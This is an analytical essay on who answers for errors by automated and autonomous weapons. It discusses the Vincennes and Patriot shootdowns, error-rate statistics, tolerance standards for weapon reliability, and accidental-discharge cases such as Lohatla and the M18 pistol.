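The seriousness of the fault depends on what else the army did. If it tested the munition on many kinds of road and used it only where it had done well, it made up for much of what it could not know about how the munition worked. If it could have bought a slightly less accurate munition whose choices its officers could check, it needs a good reason for not doing so. An army fighting off an invasion may have one. The lack of understanding also matters only if it contributed to the harm. If a broken fin had sent the munition into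 the bus, it would be irrelevant that the army could not understand the targeting software.

The legal-moral gap remains even if we blame the army for its choice, because the ministry may fully deserve blame for buying the munition and still be unable to explain the strike.

### Too little information and too much

An officer deciding whether to strike a vehicle needs some facts more than others, such as whether civilians are inside and who is standing near it. Some writers on military technology call knowledge of the morally relevant facts "moral perception". They point out that a remote operator perceives the battlefield only through machines, which can filter out too much or pass on more than one person can take in.

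A display that reduces the scene to a red frame and a percentage gives the officer too little information. It omits the bus driver's face, the suitcases and the queue at the next stop, which all matter morally. Software could also give him too much information, such as three video feeds, a heat image, scores for a dozen kinds of vehicle and a long list of recent movements on the road. The list might show that the same vehicle passes every morning at eight, but he could easily miss this while watching the video.

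In both cases the officer can truthfully say that he did not know. But if the fact was somewhere on his screens, investigators who have weeks to study the records may decide that he should have seen it. So a designer who adds information without making the important parts easy to find may make the officer look more blameworthy without making him better informed.

### The USS Vincennes

Something like this happened aboard the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared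 tapes from the ship's Aegis air defence system with the crew's testimony, minute by minute, and found that they differed on almost every important point.

| | Recorded data | What members of the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A transponder code of a type that civilian aircraft use | A military code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | Climbing throughout, to about 12,000 feet just before the captain fired | Descending; one man recalled 7,800 feet |
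| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 or 450 knots in two men's recollection |
| Route | Inside a civilian airway | Veering off the airway to attack |

The mistaken identification began with a device that reads the codes aircraft transmit. Its operator reported seeing a military code early in the flight, though the airliner was not sending one. He had aimed the device at the airfield, and it did not follow the aircraft unless he moved the setting by hand, so it may have picked up a military plane at Bandar Abbas. Another crew member then labelled the airliner as an F-14 on the large screen. One officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. Two men on a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, later recalled judging the airliner to be an Iranian pilgrim flight.

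The reports about height are harder to explain. In the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The crew's radio warnings to the aircraft also gave its height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

The captain and his senior officers worked from four large screens, which showed a flat map and could not display an aircraft's height in real time. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read its height on a small console display and compare it with an earlier figure. The captain had his large screen set to show the gunboats and did not usually rely on his own console readout. The officer who advised him on air threats had a readout in front of him but did not check it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted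 to people" he had found reliable. The map in front of him also showed the twenty-mile-wide airway as a single line, which may have made an aircraft three or four miles from the centre look out of place.

A change of track numbers may have added to the confusion. The system first labeled the airliner 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number that the *Sides* had given it. A British warship's data link soon applied the old number to a different aircraft more than a hundred miles away. One operator on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds and found an aircraft flying at 448 knots. The crew's wrong speed figures could have come from this lookup, but the tapes do not prove it.

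Medical experts suggested that stress had led the petty officer to reject data that did not fit the attack he expected. Senior officers disagreed about how much his reports had mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft, which did not answer warnings and kept coming closer.

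The crew's errors can't be neatly separated from the equipment they used. Before the report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings that blamed the crew and not Aegis. Crowe held that the system had worked as designed, but he recommended that the navy consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and said that a captain should have some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined, and Carlucci directed that the one administrative censure in the case be withdrawn, according to his memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense file.

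Wood reads the case as a failure of teamwork between people and machines rather than of opacity. He is right that the crew did not need to know how the system worked internally. But they had not allowed for a condition in which the code reader could mislead them, and their large screens did not show whether the aircraft was climbing. Either better teamwork or better equipment would have helped with both problems.

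The tapes let the navy correct its own story. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But investigators could not extract data from the display system, so they could not determine what the captain and his two senior advisers had done at their consoles. They could establish in detail what the radar had measured, but they had to rely mainly on testimony for what those three men had looked at.

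### Whether explanations improve human judgement

Software that labels objects in a video might spare later crews this sort of confusion. But the Australian Army Research Centre writes that there is no evidence yet that such labels reduce error or improve ethical decisions, partly because they have had little testing. The Inclusive Design Research Centre quotes researchers at FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, who say that techniques for explaining a network's output are useful primarily to developers looking for bugs. The researchers want more study of whether these techniques help users.

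A coloured overlay that marks which parts of a picture the software relied on can be nearly worthless as an explanation. Wood cites an example by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which software marks parts of a dog's picture as evidence for a Siberian husky, then marks almost the same parts as evidence for a transverse flute. A user who saw only the first overlay would probably find it convincing.

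Wood expects soldiers to have trouble noticing flawed explanations while using a system. Someone who has seen a system do well in many situations may come to treat its explanations as justifications, and so may miss a flawed one. An explanation can also leave out the feature that the software tends to misread, which gives the soldier no good reason to step in. Wood argues that these problems could occur, but he does not claim that all explanations are flawed in this way or measure how often they are.

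A fuller explanation might expose the weak point, but soldiers in combat have little time to read one, and Wood doubts that they could follow it without training in computer science or engineering. The *Vincennes* case supports his point about time, because an officer there did not check a height readout directly in front of him and is unlikely to have read a page of explanation.

An explanation seems most likely to help if the officer can check it faster than he could judge the vehicle without it. "Outline of a folded mast on the roof" is a useful reason if he has a clear picture of the roof and a few seconds to look at it, but a list of forty weighted features would take too long to check. The army should also test explanations on cases where the software is wrong, because one that makes officers trust every label more will seem to work as long as most labels are correct.

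### Soldiers' minds are opaque too

A sceptic may object that armies have always answered for soldiers whose minds nobody can read. Even the soldier may not know why he fired. Wood compares machines to both soldiers and combat dogs. Commanders learn through training and experience what to expect from soldiers and dogs, and he thinks they can learn what to expect from machines in the same way.

The objection is sound against requiring officers to understand a machine's internal workings, but less persuasive against requiring them to know when it fails. People can largely imagine the mistakes a soldier might make, because they see and think in similar ways. A sergeant knows without any tests that a tired sentry may mistake a bus for a military truck in fog. No sergeant would guess that a machine could mistake a bus for a radar vehicle in clear daylight because of luggage on the roof. Somebody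 has to discover such errors by testing and tell the system's users.

It is also harder to get to know a munition than a dog. A handler may work with the same dog for years, but the munition in the bus case destroys itself the first time it attacks. Its operator can use a simulator to learn how that type of munition behaves, but a software update may suddenly change how it behaves. And if five hundred munitions run the same software, all may make the same mistake about the same kind of bus, while five hundred soldiers are unlikely to share one odd habit.

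Investigators can also question a soldier after a wrongful killing. He may lie or invent a reason, but they can compare his answer with the evidence and with what his comrades say. He can also deserve blame himself, so his commander does not have to answer for the killing alone. The munition cannot share the blame, which is a reason to expect the army to know more about when the munition fails than it knows about any one soldier.

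## How reliable a weapon must be before anyone can answer for it

Testing is the main way an army finds out when a munition fails, and the buyer often gets the results as a single number. Suppose the manufacturer advertises the munition in the bus case as "98 per cent reliable". Like the 94 per cent on the officer's screen, this could mean several things. The commander could use it to judge the danger to a bus only if it were the share of the munition's chosen targets that really were radar vehicles, and only if the manufacturer had tested the munition on similar roads.

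### Reliable at what, for whom and where

Wood (2024) argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon's reliability can only be judged for a particular task and a particular user. His simplest example is a rifle that may hardly ever jam in a laboratory but jam more often in a forest, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. A trained marine will get better results in that desert than a novice, because he clears the sand from the breech. A sandstorm can make a reliable rifle unreliable within the hour.

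Reliability is therefore the probability that a system performs a stated task correctly, for stated users under stated conditions. An accurate figure can still mislead if it leaves out the task, users or conditions. Suppose the 2 per cent error rate imagined earlier comes from test launches, and that in 5 per cent of them a civilian vehicle with luggage on its roof was on the road. The munition chose a wrong vehicle in 21 per cent of those launches and in 1 per cent of the others. The average is 0.05 × 21 + 0.95 × 1, or 2 per cent. On a market morning, loaded vehicles might be on the road during half of all launches. The same munition would then choose a wrong vehicle in 11 per cent of launches.

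Even when nobody steers a munition, its error rate depends on the unit using it as well as on the munition itself. An operator who knows the bus timetable, for example, will draw a better box than one who doesn't.

Wood also discusses anti-radiation missiles, which attack radars by homing in on the strongest radio source they detect. Most cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a unit fires one where both are present and it hits the civilian transmitter, Wood blames the users, because the missile did what anyone familiar with it would expect. Blaming the users is fair when the missile's targeting rule is this simple, but less so for the munition in the bus case, whose odd errors only testing would reveal.

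### What a known error rate changes

If nobody has tested the munition, a wrong strike may surprise everyone. Once the army knows that about one launch in fifty goes wrong, the next wrong strike results from a risk that somebody accepted. The commander still can't foresee that a particular bus will be hit, but he can decide whether destroying the radar vehicles is worth the few wrong strikes he should expect over a campaign.

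An inaccurate weapon can be easier to answer for than an accurate one if the army knows the error rate of only the first. A commander who knows that a munition errs in 10 per cent of launches over farmland has to defend accepting that risk, and will often be unable to. Another munition may err in only 1 per cent of launches, but if nobody has measured this, the commander who uses it is taking an unknown risk. The second munition is still safer for people on the ground. The error rate affects whether the army may use the weapon at all, and how well the army knows that rate affects whether it can explain and defend having used it.

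### What a clean test record proves

Even if the munition never chooses a wrong vehicle in 300 test launches, the army can conclude only that this mistake is probably rare.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on p at the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. A munition with that failure rate would still get through 300 launches without a failure about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

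To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and to show that it is below one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. Nobody will launch that many real munitions, so the army has to rely on simulations and recorded images, which contain only what somebody thought to include.

The uncertainty remains even if the munition fails in some of the tests. Six failures in 300 launches is a rate of 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. Over the next 200 launches, the army should be prepared for an average of anywhere from one or two wrong strikes to eight or nine.

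The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers drove ten vehicles past the munition thirty times each, they have 300 results from only ten vehicles. If every pass by the same vehicle gives the same result, those results count as only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent. A test report that gives the number of launches without the number of different vehicles, roads and kinds of weather is therefore hard to interpret.

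### Simpson and Müller's tolerance level

Even if the army knew a weapon's error rate exactly, it would still need to know what rate would make the weapon permissible to use. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, try to work out that rate. They can't simply argue that robots are acceptable if fewer people die overall, because they work within just war theory, in which a lower death toll does not justify wronging an individual.

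The central idea is the tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. A bridge might have to stand for a hundred years, at temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees, under vehicles of up to five tons. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry over it and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the cause is rain so heavy that it could be expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge strong enough would have done more good elsewhere.

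For autonomous weapons, Simpson and Müller give public authorities the task of setting the tolerance and testing weapons against it. Engineers must build to it, and commanders must stay within the conditions for which the authorities licensed the weapon. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everybody does their part and the weapon still kills some civilians, nobody is to blame. Their example is a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. Such deaths would be tragic and would infringe the victims' rights, but nobody would have acted wrongly.

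They deny that greater autonomy would relieve commanders of responsibility, and use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out, because it is wrong to give weapons to people who are not competent to use them. This argument, like Schieman's about superiors who ignore warnings, applies to weapons that are unfit for their task, not to weapons that have passed demanding tests.

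One wrong strike does not show that a weapon fails more often than its tolerance allows. Simpson and Müller compare this with a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. If the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000, a single case does not show that the drug exceeds it. Somebody has to count the cases to find the actual rate. The company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates even if it was right to sell the drug.

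Judging a weapon by its error rate makes it hard to assign blame for any single error. Suppose the tolerance is 1 per cent, but careless engineering has produced a munition that errs in 2 per cent of launches. Over 200 launches it makes four wrong strikes on average, where two would have been tolerable. Nobody can tell which strikes the carelessness caused, so the engineers can tell each victim's family that the strike might have happened anyway. The best reply is that the engineers wrongly doubled the risk to all of these people. They are plainly to blame for that, but it doesn't show that they caused these particular deaths.

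In his own paper, Müller proposes that making or distributing an autonomous weapon that falls below the standard should be a war crime. This would be a major change from present law, which largely shields manufacturers. States would also have to agree on a number, and a state that publishes the rate at which its weapons may kill civilians by mistake invites much criticism.

### Who bears the risk

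An army that sends robots instead of soldiers spares its own people. Civilians in the country where it fights can still be harmed by the robots' mistakes, although they never agreed to this risk and seem to gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller examine this objection using an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In a population of 20 million, everyone faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger. The government can choose between policies E and F, which Lenman described, and G and H, which Simpson and Müller added.

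| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than Policy E, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of the rest. Lenman holds that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions aimed at the safety of each person affected. F does not meet this requirement, so if robots work like F, it is wrong to use them.

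Simpson and Müller argue that good enough robots work like policy G. Civilians in a war zone already face a risk from human soldiers. If robots reduce that risk, the civilians gain, although the soldiers who stay at home gain more. Policy H would be fairer, but it isn't possible with the technology. Simpson and Müller therefore require the risk to civilians to be both lower than it would be from an all-human force and as low as is technologically feasible. This rules out robots that save soldiers' lives by putting civilians in more danger, a stricter position than some military ethicists would take.

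Whether a weapon meets the first condition depends on whether risk is measured per strike or across all strikes. Suppose the munition halves the risk to civilians in each strike, but the army launches three times as many strikes because it has no pilots to lose. The civilians then face one and a half times the old risk. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons may make war more likely and treat this as a separate objection, but extra strikes within a war count directly against their first condition.

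A national average is also not enough, for the same reason they reject F. The munition might make most civilians safer and still be more dangerous than a human pilot to people who travel on buses with luggage on the roof. Lenman's principle requires precautions to protect those people as well. The army would have to find out which groups the software endangers, and either correct the software or keep the munition away from those groups.

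The comparison also requires an error rate for human forces, and nobody has a good one. Human crews do make such mistakes. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack in March 2026, according to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). The missiles came from a Kuwaiti fighter, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. But a list of such incidents doesn't show how often they happen. If human crews struck a wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, an army would need roughly 3,000 trials without such an error, under comparable conditions, to show that its robots did better.

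Simpson and Müller call the comparison between robots and human forces a difficult question. They think robots are most likely to pass this comparison where civilians seldom go or are easy to recognise, as in air combat, under water, or against tanks and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat patterns. Passing would be much harder on farmland with a bus route.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), which builds on the same paper, argues that reliable autonomous weapons would also spare young soldiers the moral burden of killing. Responsibility for mistakes would spread to other people, such as defence contractors, but this would be an improvement only if they actually answered for those mistakes.

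### Why most alarms can be false

The share of a weapon's alarms that are false also depends on how rare its targets are. Suppose software checks objects tracked by radar, and one in 1,000 is hostile. The software raises an alarm for 99 per cent of hostile objects and, by mistake, for 1 per cent of friendly ones. Out of 100,000 objects, 100 are hostile, and the software detects 99 of them. The other 99,900 are friendly and trigger 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real.

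In this example, the officer at the screen should expect about ten alarms out of eleven to be false. Most people guess that far more of them are real, because they take "99 per cent" to be the share of alarms that are correct. It is the chance that the software flags a hostile track, but the officer needs to know how likely a flagged track is to be hostile.

If one track in ten were hostile, about 92 per cent of the same software's alarms would be real. If one track in 1,000 were hostile, its makers would have to cut false alarms from 1 per cent of friendly tracks to about 0.1 per cent for even half of the alarms to be real.

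The label "radar vehicle, 94 per cent" can mislead an officer in the same way. Suppose 94 per cent of the software's red frames were correct in a test where half of the pictures showed radar vehicles. On a road where one vehicle in 1,000 is a radar vehicle, only about 1.5 per cent of the red frames would be correct.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft by mistake, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The crew sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired.

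The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the British inquiry found many contributory causes. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, rather than just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. The aircraft's equipment for answering the signal had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the sky.

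The Ministry of Defence said the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, says they had less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

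In April, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Crews with similar equipment, training and expectations are likely to make the same mistake together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between sites whose errors are independent. If each of the three sites had an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft, all three would do so only once in a million cases.

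According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If each sortie had produced one track, the software from the example above would have raised about 410 false alarms and nine real ones.

Patriot did far better than that. Its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. Yet Hawley reports that American units carried out only eleven engagements, so 18 per cent of those were mistakes. The error rate was very high per engagement despite being extremely low per flight because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

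The calculation is rough. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Eleven engagements are also too few to predict the rate of mistakes in the next war. If the same conditions recurred, the long-run share of mistaken shots could plausibly be between 2 and 52 per cent.

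The Defense Science Board concluded that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. It recommended giving operators more control, which works only if they stay alert enough to use it.

US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This may have been fair to the crew, who followed their rules. But others in the armed forces had known about both main technical weaknesses. The encrypted identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had ever had the will to fix it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley,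 developers did not fully correct this, and operator training never covered it.

This closely resembles the version of the bus case in which the test results were on file but did not reach the operator. The deaths resulted from a risk that the army's own tests had revealed. It is less clear that anybody had accepted that risk, which would have meant weighing it against the alternatives. The published British and American summaries include no rate of mistaken shots that commanders had decided to tolerate. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, much of the fault would lie with whoever should have set such a rate and made the system meet it.

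None of the nine missiles killed any coalition troops, so Patriot may well have saved more lives than the shootings took. It mostly protected troops on the ground, while the new danger fell on airmen flying overhead. The airmen also benefited if their bases were within range of Iraqi missiles, but if the danger outweighed that benefit, they were in a similar position to the unlucky million under policy F.

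Autonomous weapons will keep useful records only if someone decides in advance what they must record. Müller expects these weapons to make it easier to hold people to account, because they can keep full digital records of what they do. The Patriot batteries were highly automated, but the Defense Science Board found there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

### From the test range to the battlefield

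An army that had measured Patriot's error rate during a mock missile attack would have learned little about its error rate in Iraq in 2003, where almost everything in the sky was friendly. For twelve years the army had likewise trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded, according to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

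Testers can also neglect the people who use the weapon. The army had assumed that Patriot operators would make up for the software's known classification errors, but Hawley found that nobody had tested this. When the army tried out a new version of the software after the war, the crews had not reached the standard their training was supposed to give them, and mistaken shots at friendly aircraft were still far too common. It is hard to tell whether such crews fail because of the software or because of poor training. Hawley also warns against relying on questionnaires, because operators who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know".

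Enemies make the problem worse because they choose the conditions. The 3/n calculation assumes that the munition will meet the same mixture of cases in battle as it did in the tests. If it overlooks radar vehicles under brown tarpaulins, and tarpaulins appeared in 2 per cent of the tests, this flaw will barely lower its average result. An enemy who discovers the flaw will cover every radar vehicle with a brown tarpaulin. He might also fix dummy masts to lorries so that the army wastes its munitions on them, which could kill the drivers.

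The defence analyst Paul Scharre gives a real example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working for the Pentagon's research agency spent six days training a system to detect people, using US Marines who walked around in front of it. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach the system without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The engineers needed testers who were trying to beat the system, because even a large number of further tests with walking Marines would not have revealed the weakness.

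Updating a munition's software weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If engineers retrain the munition on pictures of loaded buses, it may get better at recognising buses but worse at recognising something else, such as cattle trucks. The 300 clean launches tested only the old version. The engineers can easily run the new version on recordings of those tests, which will catch many faults, but not those that appear only in scenes nobody recorded. An army that updates its munitions every month can't repeat 3,000 trials each time. It will have to accept a less certain error rate, update less often, or restrict each new version to places where a mistake would do little harm.

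All this requires testers, and governments can employ fewer of them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to cut its staff by about half, saying some of its work was redundant. The armed services still test their own weapons, but an independent office has less reason to overlook a bad result because it does not have to field the weapon.

A weapon that passed its tests may also be in poor condition by the time a crew has to use it. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one of their own navy's F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Both airmen ejected and survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the command investigation, which found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the error. The captain could have learned little about his own ship from an error rate measured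 with sound equipment and well-trained crews.

An army can reduce this uncertainty by recording every launch and updating its estimate of the error rate. The estimate would then reflect real roads, real weather and a real enemy. But if the army starts over inhabited farmland, it will discover the munition's remaining faults by killing the people who live there. It could instead start over empty desert and move closer to inhabited land only as the results justify it. Even then, it would learn very little in the desert about how the munition responds to buses.

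## Weapons that fire when nobody meant them to

Harbers and colleagues' other example of a design that hinders moral responsibility is a weapon that may fire accidentally. People call at least three kinds of events accidents, and only one fits that example exactly.

In the first, a weapon fires without a command. The munition in the bus case, for example, might launch from its truck because of a short circuit. In the second, the weapon carries out a command but hits the wrong thing, as the munition does when it dives at the bus. In the third, everything works. Suppose the army's own infantry capture a radar vehicle and tow it home through the operator's box. The software correctly identifies the vehicle and the munition destroys it, killing the soldiers, because nobody had considered what the munition should do about captured vehicles. The Patriot computer that classified a descending Tornado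 as a missile had also applied its criteria as written.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls all of these accidents, because it defines an accident as a failure that harms people unintentionally and counts trouble in unanticipated situations as a failure. That definition is sensible for preventing deaths, but the events differ in how they affect the control condition. If the munition launches itself, nobody has chosen to attack anything. If it dives at the bus, the commander chose to launch it but did not control which vehicle it hit. If it destroys the captured radar vehicle, he got the kind of attack he asked for, and any blame depends on whether he should have foreseen the situation.

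Even when a weapon fires by itself, its user usually has some control over where it is pointing. A pistol that goes off while pointing at the ground will probably hurt nobody, which is one reason instructors teach soldiers never to point a gun at a comrade. Users lose this protection when the machine also aims itself.

### Who answers for an accidental discharge

A soldier whose service pistol fires in its holster and wounds a comrade is blameless if he carried it as the army had trained him to and had no reason to distrust it. There may be nobody else to blame either, because even reasonable testing misses some defects. The state may still owe the wounded soldier compensation, which does not always require fault.

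Once the army knows about the defect, responsibility moves to the people who keep issuing the pistol. The soldier can report the fault and perhaps leave the chamber empty, but he generally can't refuse an order to wear the pistol. An armourer can lock it away, a senior commander can suspend use of the whole model, and the procurement office can demand a repair. If they know of the danger and fail to act without a good reason, they share the blame for the next discharge, even though nobody chose when it happened.

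They need to know only that pistols of this type can fire without a command, roughly how often, and whether age or wear makes it more likely, not which spring is at fault. At first they will usually have only a few reports, which are hard to interpret. Greg Rinckey, a former US Army lawyer, said in Michigan Public's *Sig Sauer guns hanging on soldiers’ hips may be firing without trigger pull* (2024) that most soldiers facing discipline for an unintended shot will say their finger was not on the trigger. A soldier with a faulty pistol would say the same. One report therefore proves little, but it is a reason to examine the pistol, and ignoring ten reports would be negligent.

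Whether to withdraw the weapon also depends on what the soldiers would carry instead. An army under attack may have to keep using a pistol that might fire by accident, while a peacetime garrison could replace it with rifles the same day.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, South African soldiers lined up eight anti-aircraft guns for an exercise at Lohatla, an army training centre in the Northern Cape. Each gun had two 35 mm barrels and was made by the Swiss company Oerlikon. According to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the guns stood 20 metres apart and pointed the same way, at targets up to two kilometres away. The crews had set them to manual, which meant aiming each gun and then clamping its barrels in position.

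The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung left, towards the rest of the line, and fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second. Nine soldiers died and fifteen were injured. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, instead reports eight shells in two seconds.

The guns were computerised, and within days some commentators suspected the software. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, the army's board of inquiry found a mechanical fault instead. A connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Engelbrecht reported that the police also concluded the cause was mechanical and ruled out both software and negligence.

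On Lekota's account, the crew at Lohatla had resumed firing, so this was not quite a case of a weapon firing without a command. But they lost control of the gun's direction and it turned without a command, making an ordinary burst of fire deadly.

On these findings, the crew were not to blame. The inquiry learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. According to Semono, the manufacturer had also given no information on how to correct such failures or what maintenance was required. Ten of the army's 48 guns turned out to have sheared pins. If those pins had already sheared before the exercise, the chance that eight guns picked at random would include at least one of the ten was about 87 per cent. Yet two days earlier a different battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble, so a successful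 exercise was poor evidence that the pins were sound.

The manufacturer would bear much of the blame if it knew about the foreign failure and kept quiet. But the army had used the guns since 1991, and it may have had a simpler way to prevent the deaths. Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, told Engelbrecht that end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc, were apparently missing. Young had earlier told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s.

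Young was not part of the inquiry, and he at first suspected the software, mistakenly if the board was right. But his argument about end-stops does not depend on the cause. A solid stop can keep a gun from swinging towards its neighbours whether a pin or a program has failed, so an army can use stops to guard against defects nobody has discovered. If the stops were missing, somebody may have been negligent even without knowing about the pins.

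The army did part of what taking responsibility requires. It stopped firing the guns, sent chaplains and liaison officers to the families, and explained the mechanical fault. The board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests. But Lekota, who had promised to publish the results of the investigation, announced only the main findings. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete but cited the sensitivity of the incident, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. An opposition member of parliament was still asking whether anyone had been negligent.

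### A pistol with a bad reputation

On 20 July 2025 a shot from an M18 pistol killed Brayden Lovan, a 21-year-old airman, at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. Witnesses said the pistol had gone off when an airman slammed his duty belt on a desk. The M18 is a military version of Sig Sauer's P320, which many owners had claimed in lawsuits could fire by itself. The company strongly denies this. The next day Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the country's nuclear missile bases, suspended use of the M18, and its personnel carried rifles instead, according to Military Times' *Air Force suspends use of M18 pistols after airman’s death* (2025).

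Air Force Global Strike Command inspected all 7,970 of its M18 pistols and found problems with 191, mainly worn parts, according to its *AFGSC Completes M18 Handgun Inspection, Returns to Service* (2025). It resumed using the pistol on 25 August.

By then two airmen who witnessed the shooting had changed their story. In October they pleaded guilty to making false statements. They testified that a third airman had drawn his pistol and pointed it at Lovan's chest "in a joking manner", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. After the shot, he told one of them to blame the belt and the desk. The Air Force said that laboratory tests had found no defect in the pistol and that the third airman's finger had been on the trigger. He faced a charge of involuntary manslaughter but died before trial.

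The false story was believable at first because it matched what people had already heard about the pistol. A weapon with a reputation for accidents gives its user a ready excuse, and investigators may look for a mechanical fault when they should be asking who pulled the trigger. Robots could make this excuse easier to use. An operator who deliberately sent a munition at a bus could blame the software, and few people would be surprised. A record of his commands that he could not alter would expose the lie and would also protect an honest operator whose munition really did malfunction.

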